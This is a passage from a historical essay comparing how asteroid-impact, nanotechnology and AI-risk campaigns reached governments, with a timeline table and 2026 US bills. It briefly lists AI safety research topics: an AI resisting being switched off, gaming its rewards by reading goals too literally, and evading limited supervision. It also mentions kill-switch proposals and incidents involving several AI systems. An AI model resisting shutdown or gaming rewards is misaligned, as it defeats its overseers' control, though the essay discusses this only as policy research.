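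Work like this gave skeptics something definite to check, as *Nanosystems* had done for assemblers. It had a similar weakness, because it concerned machines nobody was building. The fastest-advancing systems learned from examples and did not prove theorems before acting. The turn to mathematics is consistent with the lesson Muehlhauser drew from nanotechnology, but it came four years before his study and is a poor test of whether the lesson is correct. Public interest in AI risk rose sharply after 2014, the year Bostrom published his widely read book *Superintelligence*.

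In January 2024 MIRI reversed its earlier priorities and put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because its leaders no longer expected researchers to solve the problem in time. The next year Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that called for an international halt. In 2001 Yudkowsky had considered that kind of worldwide prohibition unenforceable.

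### Four lessons from other global risks

MIRI had looked for precedents of its own. In 2015 it published Katja Grace's studies of two earlier attempts to manage a dangerous technology: the physicist Leo Szilard's effort to keep research on nuclear fission secret, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which had also inspired Foresight's drafters.

Seth Baum was well placed to compare AI with other global risks because he had published on superintelligence, molecular nanotechnology and the consequences of an asteroid impact. His updates for 2018 alone list papers on all three. He announced his chapter making the comparison in December 2019, and the book containing it came out in April 2022.

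The chapter drew four general lessons from its four cases, according to GCRI's summary. A risk's extreme severity may not be enough to make people act. Incentives, culture and intellectual background affect how people see a risk, particularly when nobody knows how large it is. Efforts to reduce a risk often depend on the support of people who stand to lose from them. Wider social and political conditions shape both the risk and the response.

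The asteroid campaign fits the first lesson well. Astronomers had a fair estimate of the impact rate in 1941, and nobody outside their field did much about it for decades. It also fits the fourth, since the end of the Cold War gave weapons designers a reason to take an interest and made journalists suspicious of them. It provides very little evidence about the third lesson, so that evidence has to come from the other cases. Hardly anyone stood to lose from a telescope survey except scientists competing for the same modest budget, so the astronomers never had to win over a powerful opponent.

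GCRI found that global warming was the closest parallel for corporate resistance over AI. Powerful companies profit from both, and AI companies might play down the danger as the fossil-fuel industry has. Nuclear weapons offered a precedent for an arms race, and biotechnology for disputes over research that is both useful and dangerous. The main lesson from asteroids was the encouraging one that officials can come to take seriously a risk they once laughed at. George Brown's opening remarks in 1993 show how much effort that took, even for a sympathetic congressman.

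In a February 2015 update, Baum also called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a great example of confronting a future technology before it exists. The campaign asked governments to restrain their own armed forces, which is much closer to what many AI advocates now want than the asteroid campaigners' request for telescopes.

### Drexler and Foresight move into AI

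The AI groups eventually influenced the nanotechnology groups in turn. In 2011 Drexler moved to Oxford and worked with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. His main work on AI there was *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long report that questioned the usual picture of a single machine improving itself and pursuing its own goals.

Drexler expected superhuman AI to arrive as a collection of services. One system might translate, another design circuits and a third test the designs. Each would have a limited task and finish when it delivered a result. Some services would help develop better AI, so progress could still speed itself up. But the improvement would happen across an industry, and no individual system would need to rewrite itself or make long-term plans. People could then get superhuman abilities without first working out how to control a superhuman agent.

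The argument closely resembles his earlier case for building things in a factory of specialized tools instead of with a swarm of replicators. In both cases, he argued that the dangerous, independent machine was unnecessary. Somebody could still choose to build either one, and the temptation is probably greater with AI. A free-roaming replicator offers a manufacturer no advantage, whereas customers may well prefer an AI system that can carry out a long project without asking for instructions at every step.

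The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. By then the Foresight Institute had taken up AI. From 2017 it held meetings on policy for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can). It later began making grants for AI safety in areas including computer security, brain science and cooperation among many AI systems. By 2026 it was also offering grantees office space and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin.

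Foresight kept some of its old preferences when it turned from nanotechnology to AI. Its 1999 nanotechnology guidelines had relied on encryption and voluntary agreement. In *Gaming the Future* (2022), Peterson, Allison Duettmann and the computer scientist Mark S. Miller likewise put their hopes in secure computing and voluntary cooperation, and were wary of any plan that gave one institution or machine control over everyone else.

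### The asteroid that people build

Comparisons between AI and asteroids are now common, though many only convey that a danger is serious. Gizmodo's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid* described a group of futurists who considered AI much deadlier. The economist Campanella (2024) wrote that an intelligence able to marginalize humanity was as plausible as a future asteroid strike. Official and philanthropic reports also cover both. A RAND (2024) assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security examined six dangers over the next thirty years, including AI and impacts, and a 2026 report from the Global Challenges Foundation has sections on near-Earth asteroids and on AI in military decisions.

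In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used an asteroid comparison to answer the objection that superhuman AI is too far away to worry about. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would wait until the last year to start working on a defense, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take.

In Russell's analogy, astronomers have already found an asteroid on a collision course. Sagan and Ostro had advised against building defenses before finding such an asteroid, because a search would probably give decades of warning. Skeptics about AI risk can reply that nobody has yet found an equivalent threat from AI. Russell's side can answer that the danger from AI can't be calculated in advance like an orbit, so waiting for proof might leave no time to act. The two sides therefore disagree largely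 about how much warning people will get, which the asteroid comparison cannot settle.

In April 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, asked readers of *Time* to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He was alluding to a 2022 survey in which about half of the AI researchers who answered gave similar odds for AI. He compared the public's reaction with *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which politicians and television hosts dismiss an approaching comet.

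His point about complacency is reasonable, but the percentages come from different kinds of evidence. Astronomers calculated the odds for 2024 YR4, which rose above 3 percent, from measured positions. Others could repeat the calculation, and new observations then brought the odds to zero. The survey percentages were the opinions of the minority of invited researchers who replied, and no observation could correct them. They may still be right, and experts' opinions are worth something when measurements are unavailable.

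The more basic objection to the asteroid comparison is that superhuman AI will exist only if people build it, and its developers expect to profit. They could in principle decide to stop, but they have a reason to play down the danger and the money to oppose restrictions. Nobody builds or profits from an asteroid, and no company loses business if NASA finds one. Comparing AI to an approaching asteroid can hide the developers' ability to stop and their financial interest in continuing, because it makes AI sound like something that is simply happening to humanity.

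The contrast is not quite absolute, because Sagan and Ostro feared that someone might steer an asteroid into the Earth. Baum wrote related papers on the risks of using nuclear explosives against asteroids (2019) and on violent conflict in planetary defense (2020). But these dangers come from efforts to prevent impacts, while the main danger with AI comes from the product itself.

Researchers who want a precedent that involves owners, rivals and military value more often turn to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the chapter by Baum and his colleagues, as well as work on the International Atomic Energy Agency, arms treaty verification, a "Manhattan Project" for AI risk, and Szilard.

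## Why the asteroid effort reached government sooner

The US House asked for a study of asteroids in 1990. Congress ordered one on nanotechnology in 2003, and the White House began one on AI in 2016. The asteroid campaign came first, but it is less clear that it was also faster, because the people worried about AI spent years without asking governments for anything.

### How AI risk reached government

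The Singularity Institute had chosen selective support over lobbying, so the first approaches to government came from Oxford. *Unprecedented technological risks*, a policy brief by Beckstead (2014), Bostrom, Ord and others, argued that markets and politics had left extreme technological dangers underregulated, and offered some proposals. Two months later, on November 19, the British government's chief scientific adviser published an annual report on innovation and risk, according to the Oxford Martin School (2014). It included a chapter by Beckstead and Ord (2014), *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, with a section on AI. The editors noted that the contributors' views were not government policy.

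The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took up the subject on May 24, 2016, in a session transcribed as *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The chair, Nicola Blackwood, began with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute told her that very capable AI deserved attention even if it was decades away. But when she asked what legislators should do about it now, he said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and that legislators should not try to write any. He suggested only that new rules should still make sense if AI systems became far more capable.

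His institute and its allies made one proposal, for a commission like the one that examined the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. That October the committee called for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the Oxford Martin School (2016) reported. The committee's acting chair, Tania Mathias, thought it was too soon to set rules for the whole field, according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*.

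The White House finished its own inquiry the same month, after five workshops and 161 written responses from the public. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), officials judged human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years. They concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. They did recommend investing in research on long-term capabilities. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI's staff called this result very promising, which suggests they had expected little.

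On November 30, 2016, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the first congressional hearing devoted entirely to AI, according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. The witnesses included scientists from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, OpenAI and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016). Neither MIRI nor the Future of Humanity Institute testified.

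Government funding and rules for AI followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a taskforce on the most advanced models. That October President Joe Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report their safety tests; Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On November 1–2, 2023, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

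The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The European Commission had drafted the law mainly to regulate present-day uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Legislators added a requirement that makers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce large-scale risks, including difficulty keeping the models under human control.

The United States still had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three serious proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how fast a model's abilities grow. Most of that act's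 measures would take 18 months to start. Meanwhile, the White House had told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

### Counting the years

Each campaign could be dated from its first scientific statement of the danger, its founding or its first clear request to government. For asteroids, these were Watson's 1941 estimate, the 1981 Snowmass workshop (the nearest thing to a founding) and the aerospace engineers' 1990 position paper. For nanotechnology, Drexler published his warning and started the Foresight Institute in a single year, and Peterson made the first specific request on safety and feasibility at the 2003 House hearing. For AI, they were Good's 1965 article, the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000 and the 2014 Oxford brief. The date used for a study is the year a government ordered it.

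| | First hearing | First study | First funded program | First binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids: year reached | 1993 | 1990 | 1998 | 2005 |
| Years from first statement (1941) | 52 | 49 | 57 | 64 |
| Years from first organization (1981) | 12 | 9 | 17 | 24 |
| Years from first request (1990) | 3 | less than 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Nanotechnology: year reached | 1992 | 2003 | none | none |
| Years from first statement and organization (1986) | 6 | 17 | none after 40 | none after 40 |
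| Years from first request (2003) | hearing came first | less than 1 | none after 23 | none after 23 |
| AI: year reached | 2016 | 2016 | 2023 | 2024 (EU) |
| Years from first statement (1965) | 51 | 51 | 58 | 59 |
| Years from first organization (2000) | 16 | 16 | 23 | 24 |
| Years from first request (2014) | 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The asteroid campaign was well ahead of the AI campaign by calendar date, but its lead shrinks or disappears when each campaign is timed from its own start. Counting from the first scientific statement, the campaigns' times to each milestone differ by no more than two years, except for the binding rule, which the AI campaign reached five years faster. Counting from the first request, the asteroid campaign got its study sooner and its program one year sooner, while the AI campaign got its hearing and its binding rule sooner.

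Only the middle measure clearly favors the astronomers, and it depends on dating their organization to 1981. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* dates the first major search for near-Earth objects to 1973. Counting from that year, the astronomers took 20, 17, 25 and 32 years to reach the four outcomes, and the AI effort was faster on all of them. Other starting dates favor the astronomers. Burden and colleagues found an explicit warning of human extinction in a 1993 essay by the novelist Vernor Vinge. If the AI count starts with that essay and the asteroid count starts with the 1980 Alvarez paper, the astronomers were faster by 6 to 13 years on all four outcomes.

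Drexler spoke about nanotechnology to a Senate subcommittee six years after Foresight began and nine months before the astronomers' House hearing. But Drexler's hearing was mostly about the technology's benefits, and there was no hearing on its dangers until 2003.

At the same 2003 hearing, Brad Sherman asked about superhuman intelligence, and the law that President Bush signed that December told officials to consider it. Counting these could make AI the fastest of the three, with a hearing and an official instruction within about three years of the Singularity Institute's founding. But 2016 is the fairer date for AI, because nobody in government studied the danger as a result. If the test is a US federal law, the asteroid campaign was faster, since the astronomers had one in 2005 and the AI campaigners were still waiting 21 years later.

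AI advocates also chose much of their delay. The first funded program came 23 years after the Singularity Institute's founding, and 14 of those years passed before the Oxford group first approached government. The remaining nine are close to the astronomers' eight. Not all 14 years should count as voluntary, because a request in 2000 would probably have failed. Even in 2016, after Bostrom's book had made the subject respectable, White House officials set the worry aside. Still, nobody can say how a government would have answered in 2000, since the institute didn't want its help.

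The question is therefore narrower than it first appeared. The astronomers got a study within months of asking and a modest program eight years later. Nanotechnology's advocates got a study but no program. AI's advocates got money fairly quickly once they asked, but the tougher measures have stalled in Congress.

### Craters and a countable probability

Advocates of asteroid defense could point skeptical members of Congress to Meteor Crater, and astronomers could estimate roughly how often such impacts happen. The nanotechnology and AI campaigns had no evidence this solid. In a 2016 response to the White House, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued that officials should avoid alarming language because nobody had identified a quantifiable risk from runaway AI. Chemists had made much the same complaint about molecular assemblers.

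The astronomers seem to have earned some trust with their numbers. Slovic polled the public around early 1993 and found that only a quarter had heard of the impact hazard. Chapman reports that the respondents were fairly respectful of what scientists told them, but wary of plans to act against the hazard, especially military ones.

That last result is a reason not to expect too much from a probability estimate. Watson published a good one in 1941, but it led nobody in government to act for decades. The House committee's 1990 instruction did not include a figure. Morrison, who had done many of the calculations, told Congress in 2002 that policymakers did not need precise estimates of how often impacts happen or how much harm they do, because a search would settle the matter.

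A low estimate of risk can also be a reason to wait. Morrison estimated that large asteroids pose about the same risk to a person each year as one round-trip flight, and Chapman himself thought many other hazards deserved more urgent attention. AI researchers give far higher odds of catastrophe, but those odds are opinions, and officials have treated them that way. The 2016 White House report cited a survey in which half of the researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, but it called such predictions highly uncertain and maintained that the danger should not drive policy.

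Being able to count asteroids probably helped astronomers propose a solution more than it gave government a reason to act. Because astronomers could estimate how many large asteroids existed, they could promise to find 90 percent of them.

### Scientists inside the agency

Some people at NASA were concerned about asteroid impacts before Congress was. NASA's advisers brought up the danger in 1980, and Bill Brunk, who ran its planetary astronomy program, organized the Snowmass workshop. When the House wanted a study, NASA could assign it to Morrison, who already worked there.

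People inside NASA also prepared for the commitment it made in 1998. At a meeting in Breckenridge, Colorado, in May 1997, NASA managers and advisers added "Destiny" to the agency's themes, with impacts as a high priority. The space science office then added to its strategic plan the goal of finding 90 percent of the large objects within ten years. Early in 1998 Carl Pilcher appointed a panel to improve the searches. It met in Houston on March 17, two months before he announced the commitment at a House hearing. NASA staff had therefore already begun planning what the congressmen at the hearing were pressing the agency to do.

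Drexler had nobody comparable inside the federal nanotechnology program, where many scientists considered his replicators an embarrassment. AI risk advocates faced milder resistance from scientists in 2016. In a response to the White House on behalf of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Stephen Smith wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical of superintelligence and that public misconceptions should not hold back research. But he also called for public money to build a discipline of AI safety engineering, which was close to what Bostrom wanted.

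Other NASA insiders resisted the asteroid search for years, which counts against this explanation. Wesley Huntress, who ran solar system exploration and then all of space science, saw the search as a competitor to the basic research he preferred. In 1992 NASA offered a reported $1.5 million to improve existing searches, but less than $500,000 remained when it distributed the money the following year. The funds came from a grants program of about $10 million a year that supported every kind of ground-based planetary observation, so other astronomers had reason to resent the asteroid hunters. In August 1995 NASA sent Shoemaker's plan to Congress but recommended against starting the survey because of budget pressure.

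The support of sympathetic scientists helps explain how NASA could produce a plan within sixteen months of the request, but it explains much less about when NASA agreed to pay for it.

### A small request with an end

The astronomers asked for telescopes, and they could say what the telescopes would cost and when they would finish. They also kept the request separate from the much harder question of deflection, so a congressman could support the search without taking a position on nuclear explosives. Two environmental lawyers, Gerrard and Barber, concluded in 1997 that testing defenses in space would probably violate several treaties, while searching the sky was plainly legal.

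NASA's behavior fits this explanation well. It turned down the 1992 plan, a 25-year international survey costing $300 million or more in total, and then the 1995 plan, which would have cost about $60 million. In 1998 it accepted a version that began at $3 million a year and used telescopes the Air Force already owned.

The later search for smaller asteroids offers a second comparison. Congress made it a legal duty in 2005, with bipartisan support and a deadline, so it had more political force behind it than the first request. But it needed a space telescope that eventually cost about $1.2 billion, and NASA did not approve one until 2022. Some of the delay may be because smaller asteroids are less dangerous. Even so, the campaigners, the agency and the kind of work were much the same for both requests, and the expensive one took far longer to satisfy.

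The nanotechnology campaign shows that a low cost is not enough to get a request approved. The feasibility review that Peterson requested in 2003 would have cost little, but Congress ordered a study of a different question instead. Her request also had no natural end, because a finding that assemblers were feasible would have started a long argument about what to do.

The AI advocates did best when they asked for something modest. In his response to the White House, Bostrom listed four research topics that he called "shovel ready":

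- supervising a system when people can check only a little of its work;
- making sure that it does not resist being switched off;
- stopping it from earning rewards by taking its goal too literally;
- working out what people want without asking them directly.

Officials endorsed research of this general kind within months, but no one has proposed a test for when AI is safe enough that is as clear as the asteroid target. A government can know when it has found 90 percent of the large asteroids.

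### No industry to restrain

The asteroid survey threatened no company's profits, and several groups stood to gain from it. The engineers who lobbied for the 1990 request belonged to the aerospace industry's main professional society. Chapman names two advocates inside the defense establishment, Pete Worden and Stuart Nozette, who helped some of the telescope searches get funding. Weapons designers were also interested for their own reasons, but their interest did the campaign as much harm as good.

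AI is close to the opposite of the asteroid case. The US Chamber of Commerce told the White House in 2016 that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding, because AI operates within limits that people set. By 2026 even Anthropic, a leading AI developer that had built its reputation on safety, seemed to want gentler rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft federal bill the company had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. He also argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than under existing law.

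This is the most plausible account of the recent trouble in Congress, and it fits GCRI's lesson about needing support from those who stand to lose. It explains much less about the early years. No industry fought the Singularity Institute in 2001, because the institute wasn't proposing to restrict anyone. Companies also helped bring the subject to officials' attention. A founder of OpenAI testified at the first Senate hearing, and one of its researchers had asked the White House that year to fund work on keeping AI in line with its users' values before serious problems arose.

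Foresight's experience is a more direct counterexample. In 1999 there were no molecular manufacturers to restrain, yet the safety rules made no progress toward becoming law. The opposition came from scientists who wanted public money for other kinds of nanotechnology and feared that talk of gray goo would lose them public support. The explanation would therefore be better if it covered anyone with something to lose, whether profits or grants. By that standard the asteroid campaign had opponents too, but it threatened only a small part of one research budget.

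### A sponsor in Congress

Chapman's account of the period after Republicans won the House in the 1994 elections is the best evidence that George Brown and his aide Terry Dawson, who drafted the 1990 request, were important. Dawson was no longer there, and Congress held no hearing on the plan Shoemaker's group delivered in 1995. The plan lay idle for almost three years, until Dana Rohrabacher took up the cause.

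Having a sympathetic vice president was less useful. Dan Quayle, who led the National Space Council, expressed concern about impacts in a speech to the aerospace engineers, and columnists and humorists made fun of him for it. His successor, Al Gore, had listened sympathetically to Drexler in the Senate. But when the Clinton administration started a nanotechnology program worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, Drexler's concerns about replicators had no real place in it.

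The contrast between Brown and Gore suggests that a sponsor needs a specific proposal to support. Brown's committee supervised NASA, and he wanted NASA to do a kind of work it already did. In 1992 Drexler had described an appealing technology to Gore, but he had no government agency to develop it and no first step to propose.

AI legislation had many sponsors in Congress by September 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill requiring a "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate proposals. House committees had approved 11 AI bills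 over the summer, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Brown's asteroid instruction was a paragraph in a bill that NASA needed anyway, so he never needed a floor vote on asteroids alone. A legislator who wants to license AI models needs majorities in both chambers to vote for licensing itself. That is much harder, and more support from colleagues may not make up for the difference.

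### A visible event

Almost every step the asteroid campaign took followed something people could see. The usual explanation for government action is the comet that hit Jupiter in 1994, and the House science committee did approve its instruction to catalog the large objects while fragments were still falling on the planet. But the comet can't be the whole explanation, because the House had asked for its study nearly four years earlier, in 1990, after an asteroid went unnoticed in March 1989. The false alarm of March 1998 revived interest in time for the May hearing, which the committee's staff arranged in a hurry. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, note that NASA took formal responsibility for planetary defense in 2016, after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013.

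Near misses are so common that it is easy to find one shortly before any decision. The 1989 flyby became news largely because NASA exaggerated it. Attention also did not reliably produce funding. NASA advised against starting the survey only 13 months after the most spectacular collision ever observed.

The other two campaigns nevertheless follow a similar pattern. Nanotechnology had no comparable event. Joy's essay and Crichton's novel frightened people without demonstrating the danger, and the nanotechnology campaign is the only one of the three that won no funded safety program. The government response to AI risk went from a skeptical White House report to an international summit in seven years, with most of the change coming in the twelve months after ChatGPT's release. In 2016, according to an interview that MIRI quoted, President Barack Obama expected later generations to see general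 AI coming over several decades and work out what to do.

Events helped again in 2026. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory safety standards. They cited that summer's wave of incidents involving several AI systems at once and accounts from whistleblowers. Hashim and colleagues observed that by December, vague calls for action had become detailed bills. None had become law, so the incidents, like the comet, had so far led to instructions and drafts more quickly than to commitments.

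### Was the asteroid effort fast at all?

There is a good case that the asteroid effort did not reach government sooner. Half a century passed between Watson's estimate and the House's request. The Snowmass report never appeared. NASA printed very few copies of its two workshop reports and issued no press releases about them. Gene and Carolyn Shoemaker said they had received nothing from NASA in the year they helped find the comet that hit Jupiter, although the agency later took credit for the discovery. In March 1996 the Council of Europe's assembly urged its members to support a worldwide inventory of near-Earth objects, but Australia ended its search that same year.

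AI safety has done better by some measures. Britain gave its taskforce £100 million (about $125 million) in 2023, while NASA spent roughly $50 million over twelve years finding the large asteroids. The British sum is larger even after adjusting for inflation. But AI safety is a far larger job, and £100 million is tiny compared with what companies spend building the systems, so the comparison is weak evidence of which danger governments take more seriously relative to its size. It does show that a government can fund a strange-sounding risk much faster than NASA did.

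The rival view understates what the astronomers achieved, though it is right about speed and money. The asteroid effort was slow to reach government, but it got there before the other two campaigns. The astronomers finished the first task they had set themselves, late but at about the expected cost, and most of the risk from large asteroids went away. Neither of the other campaigns has measurably reduced a danger.

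### What three cases can settle

If each of the six explanations is simply present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations but only three historical cases. Isolating the effect of a sponsor, for example, would require two campaigns that differed only in whether they had one, but the asteroid and nanotechnology campaigns differ in nearly every other respect too. By 1998 the asteroid campaign had all six advantages, so its success is consistent with any one of the explanations or any combination of them.

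The advantages also share a cause. Because an asteroid is a natural object on a predictable path, its impact leaves a crater, the probability of an impact can be estimated by counting, acting on the threat harms no industry, and the remedy amounts to looking for asteroids. Even a dozen more cases would not fully separate the effects of these advantages, because natural hazards tend to have most of them and new technologies tend to lack them. The three campaigns were also not independent. AI's advocates knew what had happened to Drexler, and governments in 2023 had decades of experience with warnings about technology that earlier governments lacked.

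Comparing one campaign with itself at different times is more informative, because much stays constant. The craters, the arithmetic and the lack of an industry were the same in 1995, when NASA said no, as in 1998, when it said yes. They may have been necessary, but they cannot explain the change. By 1998 the price had fallen, Rohrabacher had taken an interest, NASA's managers had adopted the goal and a false alarm had just led the evening news. These changes came too close together to rank with confidence. The later search for smaller asteroids helps separate them, because its sponsors stayed and the law became stronger, but the price rose sharply and progress slowed.

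On this evidence, the small size of the request has the best support of the six explanations. Visible events can explain the timing, provided someone has a proposal ready, as Kingdon's account predicts. The lack of serious opponents probably made the asteroid campaign much easier, but only the AI case really tests this explanation, and there the European Union passed rules despite industry's objections. A sponsor and sympathetic insiders seem useful but replaceable. The weakest explanation is that officials acted because the probability of an impact could be calculated, since they had ignored that probability for so long. None of the six is needed to explain why governments had received no AI proposal before 2014, because the advocates had decided not to make one.

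The bills now in Congress offer a rough test of whether the size of the request matters as much as NASA's record suggests. If it does, lawmakers are likely to pass something like FRONTIER, the least demanding of the three, well before they let a regulator limit how quickly AI improves. If a law as strong as SAFE passes first, perhaps after another summer of incidents, that would suggest that a sufficiently alarming event matters more than the size of the request.
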